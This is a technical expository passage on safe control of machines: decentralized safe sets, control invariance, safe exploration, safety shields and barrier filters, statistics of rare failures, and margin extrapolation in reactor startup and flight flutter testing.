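Bouguerra and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated scenarios. In one, a robot that could not stop, like an aeroplane, flew through corridors too narrow to circle in. In another, a robot had to pass under a descending trash compactor, and others involved following a target or slipping past sentries. The calculation took 6 to 20 minutes per scenario. The robot then needed only a table of safe actions and a one-step lookahead, and it never broke a constraint. But the table is valid only for obstacles whose future movements the designer knows, which excludes most pedestrians.

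### Safe parts that make an unsafe whole

Grid methods become impractical beyond three or four state variables, so engineers are tempted to split a large system into parts and compute a safe set for each. Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, give an example in which this fails. Two quantities share one control u, which can take any value from −1 to 1:

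- x₁ changes at the rate x₁ + u
- x₂ changes at the rate x₂ − u

Both quantities must stay between −1 and 1. When both equal 1, choosing u = −1 holds x₁ in place and choosing u = 1 holds x₂ in place. Each part is therefore viable on its own, but no single value of u holds both.

The error extends well beyond this one state. Adding the two equations cancels u, so the sum x₁ + x₂ grows at a rate equal to itself whatever the controller does. Only states where the sum is exactly zero are viable forever, and they form a diagonal line across a square. If we analysed the parts separately, we would conclude that the whole square is safe.

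The delay before failure also has no upper limit here. If both quantities start at 0.01, the best possible control postpones failure for 4.6 units of time. Each time the starting values are made ten times closer to zero, the delay grows by another 2.3 units, so no finite lookahead can catch every false clearance.

Kaynama and Oishi prove that combining the parts gives the exact answer when the parts do not influence each other and each has its own control and limits. Many real parts share a control. One team certifying a car's brakes and another certifying its steering may each assume the full grip of the tyres, but a car in a bend has to divide that grip between braking and steering.

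### How a smaller set can be less safe

Removing extra states from an estimated safe set can make a machine less safe, even though false clearances are the worse error.

Suppose a machine has only two viable states, A and B. From A, the only action that avoids failure leads to B, and from B, the only such action leads back to A. A walking robot that has to keep shifting its weight from one leg to the other is roughly in this position. The machine can stay in the set {A, B} forever. An engineer who is less sure about B might remove it and keep only {A}, but the machine has to leave {A} at the next step.

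The set {A} is still an inner approximation, because it contains only viable states. But it is no longer control invariant, since no action keeps the machine inside it. A safety filter that enforces {A} therefore has no action it can allow. It uses whatever fallback its designer provided, and any fallback other than moving to B causes a failure that the larger set would have prevented.

The same mistake is easy to make with a car. Suppose a designer correctly requires a distance of at least v²/12 from the obstacle, then adds a rule for extra safety that the car must never come within 20 m of it. At 30 m/s and 76 m, the car satisfies both rules, but even under full braking it crosses the 20 m line at 15 m/s. It would still stop 1 m short of the obstacle, but a controller that must keep the car from crossing the line has no allowed plan left. To add the buffer properly, the designer has to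 recompute the boundary and require at least v²/12 + 20 m, which is 95 m at 30 m/s.

Some control-invariant sets remain control-invariant when shrunk. In a linear system, halving the starting state and every action halves the whole path, so a half-size copy of a control-invariant set, centred on a state of rest, is also control-invariant if the smaller actions are available. *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) mentions this kind of scaling as a way to fit a set inside a machine's limits. For other systems, someone has to check that the smaller set is still control-invariant, and the percentage that Kalisiak and van de Panne proposed needs the same check.

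Training a better controller does not help if the problem is the set itself. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains neural networks to stay inside a chosen set, but notes that for some sets no controller can do this. A learned estimate of the viable set is rarely exactly control-invariant, so *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) relies on a weaker condition.

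### Growing the set outward

A conservative set is more reliable if engineers grow it from states they know to be safe, such as rest, than if they shrink a guessed set. They add a state only if some action takes the machine from there into the existing set without breaking a limit, so each new state has a checked route to safety. The set is control-invariant at every stage, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that every control-invariant set of allowed states lies inside the largest safe set. If the model is right, growing the set this way therefore cannot label an unsafe state safe.

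*Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) calls this the inside-out approach, and calls cutting back from the limits outside-in. The car shows what happens when the computation stops early:

- **Inside-out:** The engineer starts with the car stopped in front of the obstacle. After growing the set by 2 s of braking, it contains speeds up to 12 m/s, each with enough room to stop. The set is too small, but safe to use.
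- **Outside-in:** The engineer starts with every state short of the obstacle and removes those from which a crash within 2 s is unavoidable. The remaining set still contains a car at 30 m/s and 50 m, which cannot stop in time.

After 5 s, both methods give the right boundary at 30 m/s. But for many systems the outside-in process never finishes, and according to *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, its intermediate sets are not control-invariant. By contrast, *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) calls the inside-out method for linear systems an "anytime" algorithm, because an engineer can stop it at any stage and use the result.

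Cutting back the estimated safe set is also sound if every step is exact and the cutting continues until nothing more needs removing, as in the work of Bouguerra and colleagues. It can be unsafe if the cutting stops early or follows a rule that ignores how the machine moves.

Growing outward requires a safe place to start. For a machine that cannot stay still, that place must be a cycle it can repeat forever, such as an aeroplane's holding pattern. In the two-state example, an engineer has to begin with {A, B}, because neither state is safe to stay in.

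### Exploring outward with data

These methods need a model that shows which states break a limit. A rover on unknown ground has no such model, so it must measure the terrain as it goes. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm that grows a safe set from such measurements. The algorithm takes the result of each move as known and estimates which places are safe. A place is safe if some measurable quantity there, such as how gently the ground slopes, is above a threshold.

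1. The rover starts in a small region known to be safe, within which it can get from any place to any other.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a quantity at unvisited places from measurements nearby, gives a range for the quantity at each place. The true value lies in that range with a stated confidence.
3. The algorithm takes the low end of the range at places it already counts as safe, and works out how far away the quantity must still be above the threshold. This requires a limit on how fast the quantity can change with distance.
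4. Of the new places that pass, it keeps only those that the rover can reach from the safe region and from which it can return through safe places.
5. The rover takes the shortest safe route to the most uncertain place where a measurement might enlarge the region, measures there, and repeats the process.

For example, if the quantity is at least 3 units above the threshold at some place and can change by at most 0.5 units per metre, every point within 6 m of there passes the third step.

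The return condition replaces a long lookahead. A rover that rolls into a crater with steep walls has not failed yet and may never attempt a forbidden slope, but it is stuck. The algorithm only has to find a safe way back to places it already classifies as safe, without predicting when trouble would appear.

Turchetta and colleagues tested this on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 m area of Mars, with a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30°. They set the threshold at 25° to leave a margin. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Their algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without entering the crater. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version that checked only whether the rover could return, and not the slope, went over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.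 A third version avoided danger but did not look for measurements that would enlarge the safe region, so it explored only a small part of the area.

They also prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the algorithm never visits an unsafe place and eventually finds every place it can safely reach, to a given accuracy. The experiment did not use the settings the proof requires. For a 1% chance of failure over 525 measurements, the formula in the proof extends each range more than 600 standard deviations either way, even if its term for the information gained is as low as 1. In the experiment, the ranges extended about 1.4 standard deviations. That setting was meant to provide safety in each round, not over the whole journey, and a 1% risk in each of 525 independent rounds would make at least one failure almost certain. The test therefore supports the method's design but provides little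 evidence about the guarantee.

The estimated safe set can also be too large if the assumed limit on how fast conditions change is too low. If the quantity in the earlier example can actually change by 1 unit per metre, only places within 3 m are sure to be safe, and the method may wrongly clear those between 3 and 6 m. The method also needs measurements that reveal danger immediately. In Liski and Salanié's model, crossing the threshold has no visible effect until the catastrophe, so the readings would stay normal and the estimated safe region would keep growing past the threshold.

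Exploring the whole safe region can waste effort if the goal needs only part of it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, therefore keep two sets, similar to the inner and outer approximations of Monnet and colleagues. The pessimistic set contains decisions that are safe even if the unknown quantity is as low as the data allow, and the optimistic set contains those that might still be safe. An ordinary planner proposes decisions from the optimistic set. If a proposal is not yet in the pessimistic set, the algorithm takes safe measurements until it can clear the proposal or rule it out. In their experiments, this needed much less data than exploring the whole safe region.

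Recent work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to environments where the same action can have different results. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) covers the case where the model of the machine's movements is also uncertain. A better model enlarges the safe zone, and a larger zone provides data for a better model, so the paper's method improves both together. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a controller collected data on a simple benchmark and a system of three connected tanks without any observed violation, but it had not yet been tested on hardware.

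### Safe regions that exploration cannot reach

Exploration that visits only safe states cannot leave a safe region surrounded by unsafe states. For example, a rover that starts on one plain cannot reach a second safe plain if every route between them crosses dangerously steep slopes. It could explore the second plain only by landing there.

Controller settings are different, because an engineer can change one from 2 to 8 without trying the values in between. But SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm for tuning controllers safely, assesses whether a new setting is safe by its similarity to settings already known to be safe. If settings from 1 to 3 and from 7 to 9 are safe but those in between are not, SafeOpt starting at 2 never tries 8, even if 8 would work better.

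*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) overcomes this by monitoring the machine while it tries a new setting. The method first learns which known settings can serve as backups, and from which states each backup keeps the machine safe. It then tries settings far from the known ones. If the machine reaches the edge of the states from which a backup works, the method switches to that backup and ends the trial. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the method finds the best safe setting while avoiding failure with high probability. It also reports tests on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm.

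This works only if the machine reaches that edge before failure becomes certain and the switch happens in time. If the learned set of backup states wrongly includes a state, the machine would lose that protection there while running on an untested setting.

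## Experiments on what caution buys and costs

Researchers who test cautious controllers have to measure both how often the machine fails and how well it does its task, because a controller can avoid every failure by hardly moving. Most of these experiments are simulations, so a crash damages nothing.

### A penalty that outweighs the delay

In 2021 Thomas and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such a program usually has to crash the machine it controls before it learns to avoid crashing. Their program learns a model of the machine and practises on short simulated futures, so it can predict some failures without causing them. They assume that the needed lookahead, H*, is finite, but they don't assume its value is known.

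The program earns a reward between r_min and r_max at each step, and values a reward one step later at γ times as much, with γ slightly below 1. A machine that fails stays failed and pays a penalty C at every later step. The penalty has to be large enough for the program to prefer every safe action to every unsafe one:

- An unsafe action leads to failure within H* steps. At best, it earns r_max for H* steps and then pays C forever, which is worth (r_max × (1 − γ^H*) − C × γ^H*)/(1 − γ).
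- A safe action allows the machine to avoid failure forever. At worst, it earns r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ).

The safe action is worth more if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the smallest sufficient penalty grows quickly with the delay:

| H* (steps) | Penalty per step must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 151 |

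The penalty has to grow because discounting shrinks a loss that starts later, as it did for slow catastrophes in Liski and Salanié's model. Suppose an engineer sets the penalty C at 0.11, expecting failure within 10 steps, but failure actually takes 100. A course that earns 1 per step until it fails is then worth about 59, while a safe course that earns 0.5 per step is worth 50, so a program that correctly maximises its reward chooses the course that fails.

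The number of steps the program forecasts, H, should ideally exceed H*, but longer forecasts accumulate more error. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps on four simulated robots. Three had to run without falling, and the fourth had to run without touching the ground with its head. Ten steps worked slightly better, so they used 10 throughout. They did not measure H* for these robots, so it is unknown whether 10 steps was enough to meet the theorem's condition.

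One experiment compared the program with a version that had no penalty and with four safe-learning methods that had no model of the machine. The program earned at least as much reward as those four methods with a fraction of their violations, though it still had some. In a separate test with the penalty C fixed at several values, larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

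The proof also requires the program to evaluate each action by the worst outcome its models allow. In the experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged the models' predictions instead, because this worked better. They suspect that the worst-case estimate was too conservative and discouraged exploration. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the program that produced the good results.

### A simulated arm with a short lookahead

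In much more recent tests, Lunardi and colleagues varied the lookahead, the size of the safe set and the accuracy of the model separately. They simulated a six-joint robot arm, with two joints held still, that had to reach a target close to a ball and the floor. Each controller made 400 attempts from the same random starting positions. An attempt lasted 4 s, in steps of 5 ms, and failed if the arm hit something or exceeded a joint limit.

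The estimated safe set consists of states from which the arm can stop within 45 steps. A neural network, trained on 600,000 states at the edge of this set, predicts the highest safe joint speed for each position and direction of movement. As a safety margin, the controllers reduce this speed by a chosen percentage.

Because a learned estimate is rarely control-invariant, Lunardi and colleagues define wider classes of set that the machine may leave, as long as it can return in time. The set {A} from the earlier two-state example belongs to one of them, since the machine can always be back in A two steps later. The classes, from narrower to wider, are:

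- **Up-to-N-step sets:** for some number K, no greater than N, the machine can return from every state in the set in exactly K steps.
- **Within-N-step sets:** the machine can return from every state within N steps, but the number may differ between states.
- **Back-and-forth sets:** the condition applies to states a certain number of steps before the set. In the widest version, there is some number r such that a machine able to reach the set in r steps can also reach it at some later step, up to N.

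Two of their controllers use these sets in new ways. The receding-constraint controller starts with a plan that enters the safe set at, say, step 20. It requires the plan to be in the set at step 19 in the next cycle, at step 18 in the cycle after that, and so on. In each cycle it also looks for a plan that also ends in the set, and when it finds one, it moves the requirement to the plan's final step. The parallel-constraint controller solves a separate problem for each step at which the plan could be in the set, and uses the solution that is in the set at the latest step.

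The receding-constraint controller needs an up-to-N-step set to guarantee recursive feasibility. Lunardi and colleagues correct an earlier paper's claim that a within-N-step set was enough. With a within-N-step set, the state that meets the requirement can change from cycle to cycle, and its return time can change too, so the controller may never be able to move the requirement later. The parallel-constraint controller needs only the widest class.

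To see whether real estimates belong to these classes, the researchers tested 100,000 states near the edge of each of two learned sets. In the set for this task, 0.91% of the states violated ordinary control invariance, but only 0.02% violated the widest condition. In the second set, the figures were 0.72% and 0.07%. Neither set fully met any of the conditions, so the proofs don't strictly apply to them.

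With a lookahead of 15 steps (0.075 s), a controller with no constraint on where its plans ended failed in almost 70% of attempts, while one whose plans had to end at a standstill never failed. A third controller, which only penalised plans for ending outside the safe set, failed more often than the new controllers at lookaheads of up to 30 steps.

Lunardi and colleagues measured performance by a cost that combines distance from the target with effort. They compared each controller's cost with that of the best movement they could find with the whole 4 s known in advance. With a lookahead of 45 steps, the standstill controller's cost was always more than 30% above this reference. The controllers that used the safe set were about 15% above it with a small margin and 18% with a large one. With margins above 30%, the receding-constraint controller failed in less than 2% of attempts. A larger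 margin raises the cost mainly because the arm more often aborts its movement, stops far from the target and has to start again.

Despite their caution, the new controllers had a slightly lower cost than the unconstrained controller, because the unconstrained one often overshot the target. But the comparison leaves out every attempt in which any controller failed, so it doesn't measure how caution affects cost in the hardest cases.

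The test of model errors moved five joints around a window-shaped frame, with random changes to the masses and other inertial properties of the arm's links. Failures became more frequent as the errors grew, except with the standstill controller. Adding small safety margins to the joint limits and obstacles reduced the failures. With the smallest margins, the receding-constraint and parallel-constraint controllers had about 10% fewer failures than the unconstrained controller and those that constrained only the end of the plan.

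### Shields that get in the way

A shield with a single backup manoeuvre can prevent a machine from ever finishing its task. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues compared ordinary model predictive shielding with a version that looks for more rewarding actions than the backup, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. When the learned controller proposes an unsafe action, the dynamic shield searches five steps ahead for the most rewarding actions that keep the backup available at every step. To compare the options, it adds the reward over those five steps to the controller's estimate of the reward after them. If the search fails, it uses the ordinary backup, so the safety guarantee is the same.

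They tested both shields in 13 simulated environments, eight of them with moving obstacles. In the hardest, a vehicle had to pass through openings in two rotating circular walls to reach a goal in the middle. The table gives the results for a vehicle that can accelerate in any direction.

| Environment | Interventions per attempt, plain | Interventions per attempt, dynamic | Final reward, plain | Final reward, dynamic |
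|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rotating wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick rotating walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |

With the thick walls, the plain shield pushed the vehicle back whenever it tried to enter the first opening. In most runs, the vehicle still could not get through that opening by the end of training. In many environments, the plain shield intervened more often as training went on, because the controller learned to head straight for the goal. The difference in reward was small in most of the simpler environments, and in one of them, a car climbing a hill, the plain shield earned slightly more.

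Three learners without shields did worse still. They learned to limit or avoid collisions through penalties and similar changes to their objective. None earned a positive reward in any of the eight environments with moving obstacles. One rarely collided in most of these environments, but it had learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

The dynamic shield needs an exact model of a world without randomness. Its search took 0.4 s per step in unoptimised code, which is too slow for many machines. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with enough search, the reward lost during recovery is at most proportional to γ^n when the search looks n steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, looking five steps ahead would reduce that bound by only 5%, so the theorem explains little of the improvement in the table.

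*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) drops the requirement for an exact model. The shield learns from data how the machine moves, but it starts with a backup controller and a small set of states in which that controller is known to work. For each proposed action, the shield calculates a region that should contain the machine, with a chosen probability, at each later step under the backup controller. It allows the action if all these regions lie within the limits and the last one lies within the small set.

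At the end of training, the shield had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks, although there were some early on, before the model was accurate. In seven tasks, it earned the highest reward, counting ties, of the methods with no violations. Two of the methods it was compared with were Banerjee and colleagues' shields, which had an easier problem because they had an exact model and no noise.

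Unshielded learners, which only limited violations on average, sometimes earned far more reward than shielded ones. In one task, a cart had to move at a set speed while balancing a pole. The shielded learner earned 31. One unshielded learner earned 152 and stayed safe with 98% probability, and another earned 171 and stayed safe with 81% probability. In an obstacle task, an unshielded learner earned 34 against the shielded learner's 23, but had zero probability of staying safe. Some of the reward that a cautious learner appears to give up can therefore be earned only by breaking the limits.

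A machine can also get a perfect safety score while doing nothing useful. In a task where a one-legged robot had to hop forward, the shield intervened at every step of the 1,000-step trial, and the robot earned exactly 1,000, the full bonus for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small set in which it works, and say that finding larger sets for such robots is still an open problem.

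### Stuck in front of a gap

Filters based on barrier functions have a similar problem in narrow passages. A barrier function is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter lets the function fall no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so a robot has to slow down as it approaches the edge. If the robot doesn't know exactly where it is, the filter needs an extra margin for the error. When that margin is large enough for the worst possible error at any location, it can block a gap that the robot could safely pass through.

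*Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025), a master's thesis from TU Delft, measures this effect in simulation. A square robot with a 1.41 m diagonal had to pass through a series of openings 1.75 to 2.5 m wide. With a worst-case margin, the filter needed 0.97 m of clearance beyond the diagonal, so the robot got stuck. Using the actual sensor error at each place reduced this to 0.45 m, which was still too much for the narrowest opening.

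A third filter got the robot through. It also estimated how quickly the barrier function could change near the robot, instead of using the steepest change anywhere. When the robot made too little progress near an obstacle, the filter ignored the most extreme of these estimates and lowered the speed limit. The narrowest opening determined its recorded clearance of 0.34 m, so the filter might have worked with less clearance.

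No run in this comparison ended in a collision, but the filter's worst-case guarantee applies only when it uses every estimate. In the narrow passage, van Dolderen therefore gave up part of the guarantee to let the robot move. The improvement also depended on good sensors, since even the third filter left the robot stuck when the maximum sensor noise rose from 0.10 to 0.15 m.

Margins can stop a robot in open space too. Suppose a robot must plan to stay 1 m from every obstacle, and its backup manoeuvre brings it to rest exactly 1 m away. A small error in its estimated position can then put it inside the forbidden zone, where no new plan may start. *gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) avoids this by requiring the backup manoeuvre to end further from danger than safety alone demands, so that the robot can move on after stopping.

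The gatekeeper method follows the ordinary planner for as long as possible. It simulates the machine following the planned path and then switching to a backup manoeuvre. It tests several switching times and commits to the latest one that keeps the whole path safe. If none works, the machine continues on the last path that passed the check.

Agrawal and colleagues simulated a helicopter that had to follow the edge of a spreading wildfire at a distance of 100 m and a speed of 15 m/s. Its backup manoeuvre was to fly directly away from the fire. They compared gatekeeper with the planner alone and with two other safety methods. FASTER keeps a backup path calculated from simplified dynamics, and the other method blends the planner's commands with those of the backup.

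| Method | Closest distance to the fire | Mean distance | Mean speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 32 m inside it | 98 m | 15.1 m/s | Entered the fire three times |
| FASTER | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s | Safe, but trapped in a pocket of the fire |
| Blended backup | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s | Safe |
| gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s | Safe |

Compared with the planner alone, gatekeeper reduced the mean speed by less than 2%, while blending reduced it by a third. Both had the same backup available, so most of the speed lost with blending came from using the backup too early.

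### Tests on physical robots

Physical tests add friction, delays and imperfect sensors, but they are usually short and compare fewer controllers. Lunardi and colleagues ran only the receding-constraint controller on a real arm, with all six joints moving. A person held a box for the arm to follow and deliberately led the arm towards the obstacles, but the arm broke no limits.

The experiment did not test how well the controller corrects errors. Joint friction was so high that Lunardi and colleagues had the controller plan from its own last prediction instead of the measured position, and the arm's built-in controller followed the plan. The complete software cycle also missed its 10 ms deadline about 8% of the time, which they expect a faster programming language to fix.

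Agrawal and colleagues also flew gatekeeper on a quadrotor drone among previously unknown obstacles, which the drone mapped from camera images during the flight. Its backup manoeuvre was to stop and turn on the spot. In some flights, gatekeeper filtered a human pilot's commands to prevent collisions, which is a demanding test because a pilot may command anything.

People are harder to avoid than walls because they move. A filter that keeps a drone out of every place a person could reach within the next second or two will soon leave it nowhere to fly. The filter in *HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker condition. For each moment ahead, it calculates all the places the drone could reach after its next action and all the places the person's body could occupy. The two regions may overlap, but the person's region must never contain the drone's whole region, because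 then the drone would have no safe place left.

The method models the person's body in detail for the first 0.2 s and as one large cylinder afterwards. A learned forecast of the person's movement helps the drone choose an efficient path, but the safety condition does not use it, so a wrong forecast makes the flight less efficient without weakening the condition. In the reported experiments, the drone avoided collisions without excessive caution, both in simulations with recorded human movements and in real flights. The comparison methods, based on barrier functions and on forecasts, either failed to avoid collisions or were excessively cautious.

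The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the person stays within given limits on speed and acceleration and that the drone measures both positions without error. Schaefer and colleagues also assume recursive feasibility instead of proving it, even though safe places may exist at every future moment without a single flight path connecting them. They check each body part separately, so at later moments the drone's region could extend outside each part's region and still lie entirely within the person's combined region.

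### Does the loss have to last?

A safety filter need not reduce the performance a program finally learns, although these experiments give the impression that safety always does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which lets every safe action through and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. With this filter, the program can bring about exactly the same actions as someone who knew which actions were safe and chose only among those. If it learns the best behaviour possible with the filter on, it has therefore also learned the best safe behaviour.

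The theorem has several conditions:

- The filter knows the largest control-invariant set within the limits, and overrides an action only if it could take the machine out of this set.
- Every training run starts inside the set.
- The filter, the rewards and the way the machine responds do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning method converges on the best behaviour.
- The same filter stays on after training.

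Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car in two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter used a learned estimate of which states are safe. It had fewer violations than either of two unfiltered learners, but it still had some. The other simulated a fallback manoeuvre and let an action through only if the car could still stop safely within a fixed time. It had no violations in five training runs on each task.

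With either filter, the car ended up earning at least as much reward as with the unfiltered learners. In the circle task, the car with the simulated fallback learned fastest and earned the most reward, probably because it spent no time on crashes.

Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The learned filter let some unsafe actions through, and the filter with the simulated fallback may block some safe ones, as can any shield with a single backup manoeuvre. The tests therefore show that a good filter can be harmless in two fairly simple tasks, but they don't confirm the theorem's first condition.

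When a filter's safe set is too small, some of the loss is permanent. With the 60 m view from the earlier example, the car can safely drive at 26.8 m/s, but a filter that assumes braking of only 4.5 m/s² limits it to 23.2 m/s, regardless of training.

Banerjee and colleagues' results suggest a different cause of lasting loss. Their two shields allow the same actions and differ only in what they do when they block one, so by Oh and colleagues' reasoning the best behaviour available is the same under both. Yet with the thick rotating walls, the controllers ended with rewards of −0.9 and 13.0. The controller with the plain shield had not converged, because the shield kept returning it to places where it learned nothing useful. Final performance therefore depends on both the size of the safe set and the choice of backup.

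The theorem compares a filtered program with the best safe behaviour, not with behaviour that breaks the limits. It doesn't cover reward lost during training, or a world that changes, such as a street where people learn how a car behaves. Where the theorem applies, the reward lost to caution comes from the safe actions a filter blocks and the learning it disturbs, so a more accurate filter can reduce the loss without adding risk.

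### Rare and late failures

The standstill controller never failed in 400 simulated attempts, but this is limited evidence of its reliability because the attempts lasted 4 s each, or 27 minutes in total. A controller that failed on average once every nine minutes would still have a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. Showing by trials alone, with 95% confidence, that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours without a failure, or 2.7 million such attempts. Van Dolderen's third filter completed six runs without a collision in the main comparison, which is compatible with a collision rate of almost 40%.

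Experimenters can learn more from each trial by starting where failure is most likely, as Lunardi and colleagues did when they tested 100,000 states near the edge of their sets. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the probability of failure instead of estimating it from random samples, which seldom contain rare events. But their calculation assumes that prediction errors follow a normal curve far into its tails, where data are scarcest.

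Their guarantee also weakens over time. In the hopping task, the shield allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step, which adds up to as much as 10% over a trial of 1,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the bound would reach 100% and guarantee nothing. They show how to keep the total below 10% forever by making the shield stricter at every step. But after 1,000 steps, the allowed risk would be about 1 in 100 million per step, which is too small to check by experiment.

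A trial can also end before a failure appears. Suppose a machine passes the point of no return at a random moment during a 4 s trial and fails some time later. If the delay is 0.2 s, trials miss 5% of these failures. If it is 3 s, they miss 75%, and if it is more than 4 s, they miss all of them and count each as a success.

Short trials work for Lunardi and colleagues' robot arm, which can stop from any state in the intended safe set in less than a quarter of a second. They would be too short for an aquifer or a structure that weakens over years, and we can't infer from the robots in these experiments how often such systems fail late. A trial has to last longer than H* to catch every failure that begins early in it, so an experimenter who doesn't know H* can't tell how long to run the trial.

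## What systems in service show

A trial that only counts failures gives little information about rare or late ones. Reactor operators and flight-test crews instead measure a quantity that changes as a system nears its limit, so they can estimate how much margin is left before anything goes wrong. Cars and airliners use simpler rules and automatic warnings, and their records give some idea of the drawbacks of caution in daily use.

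### Bringing a reactor to criticality

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. Below k = 1, the chain reaction dies out unless a separate source keeps supplying neutrons. At k = 1, the normal operating state, the reactor is critical and the reaction sustains itself. If k rises too far above 1, power can increase faster than anyone can respond.

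Operators raise k by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons. While k is below 1, each neutron from the source leads to a total of M = 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. M grows without limit as the reactor approaches criticality. Its inverse, 1/M = 1 − k, is easier to extrapolate because it falls to zero.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) teaches the method in a training handbook. As DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* explains, operators usually don't know the strength of the source, so they estimate 1/M by comparing count rates from a neutron detector:

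1. Record the count rate before moving the rods.
2. Withdraw the rods a limited distance and wait for the count rate to settle.
3. Divide the original count rate by the new one to estimate 1/M.
4. Plot the result against rod position and extend the line to zero, which gives the predicted critical position.
5. Choose a next step that stops short of this position, and repeat.

The first three columns of the table come from a worked example in DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication*. The last column comes from extending a straight line through the two latest readings.

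| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | 1/M | Predicted critical position (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

The first prediction is almost 9 inches too far, because the first two inches of withdrawal had less effect than later ones. An operator who covered two thirds of the predicted distance would have passed the critical position by about 2 inches. DOE's example avoids this by withdrawing the rods only 2 inches at a time. An operator could also limit each step to half of the predicted distance. From 2 inches, that would bring the rods to at most 12 inches, just short of criticality. This limit keeps the rods short of criticality as long as the predicted distance is less than twice the true remaining distance.

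This rule can fail when the signal lags. In another of DOE's examples, a step takes the reactor halfway to criticality, and the count rate doubles from 42 to 83 per second. If the operator reads the detector too early, when the count rate has risen only half that much, the critical position will appear on the plot to be about twice as far away as it is. A step of half the predicted distance would then take the reactor to criticality. The risk of reading too early grows near criticality because fission chains last longer there, so the count rate takes longer to settle.

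If the signal never comes, for instance because the detector is faulty or badly placed, 1/M stays near 1 and the limit seems very far away. Operators therefore must confirm that the detector responds to neutrons before they rely on a steady reading.

### Widening an aircraft's flight envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds and altitudes at which it may fly. One limit on this range is flutter, a vibration of the wings or tail that draws energy from the airflow. Vibrations die away after a disturbance when the aircraft is below its flutter speed, but above that speed they grow and can tear the aircraft apart.

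Test crews measure damping, which describes how quickly vibrations die away. Damping is positive below the flutter speed and reaches zero at that speed. The crew starts at a speed with ample damping, shakes the structure and records its response. Engineers estimate the frequency and damping of each type of vibration, plot the damping against speed and extend the trend to zero. They then choose the next speed and repeat the test. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) reviews decades of equipment and calculation methods for this work.

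The report *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* explains why one group of testers adopted such a routine. After flutter developed at a speed lower than one the aircraft had already flown, they began to pulse the control surfaces and fire small explosive charges while building up speed. In one case, they predicted flutter correctly by extrapolating from how fast vibrations decayed at lower speeds. In another, they could not make a valid extrapolation.

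The original incident also shows that surviving a condition once doesn't always mean it will be safe again. An aircraft's flutter speed can change with altitude, fuel and the loads it carries, so a speed that was safe on one flight may not be safe on the next, whereas in Tsur and Zemel's aquifer a level that has proved safe once stays safe.

Extrapolation works best when damping falls steadily. If the damping ratio is 0.06 at 300 knots, 0.05 at 350 and 0.04 at 400, a straight line through those points reaches zero at 600 knots, the predicted flutter speed. But if the ratio stays at 0.05 from 350 to 400 knots and then drops to zero at 430, the readings up to 400 knots don't show the drop coming, and a routine step to 450 takes the aircraft past its flutter speed. Limiting each step to half the predicted distance to flutter would not prevent this, because a flat line never reaches zero. The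 crew also needs a fixed upper limit on the step, which protects them only if it is smaller than the distance over which damping collapses.

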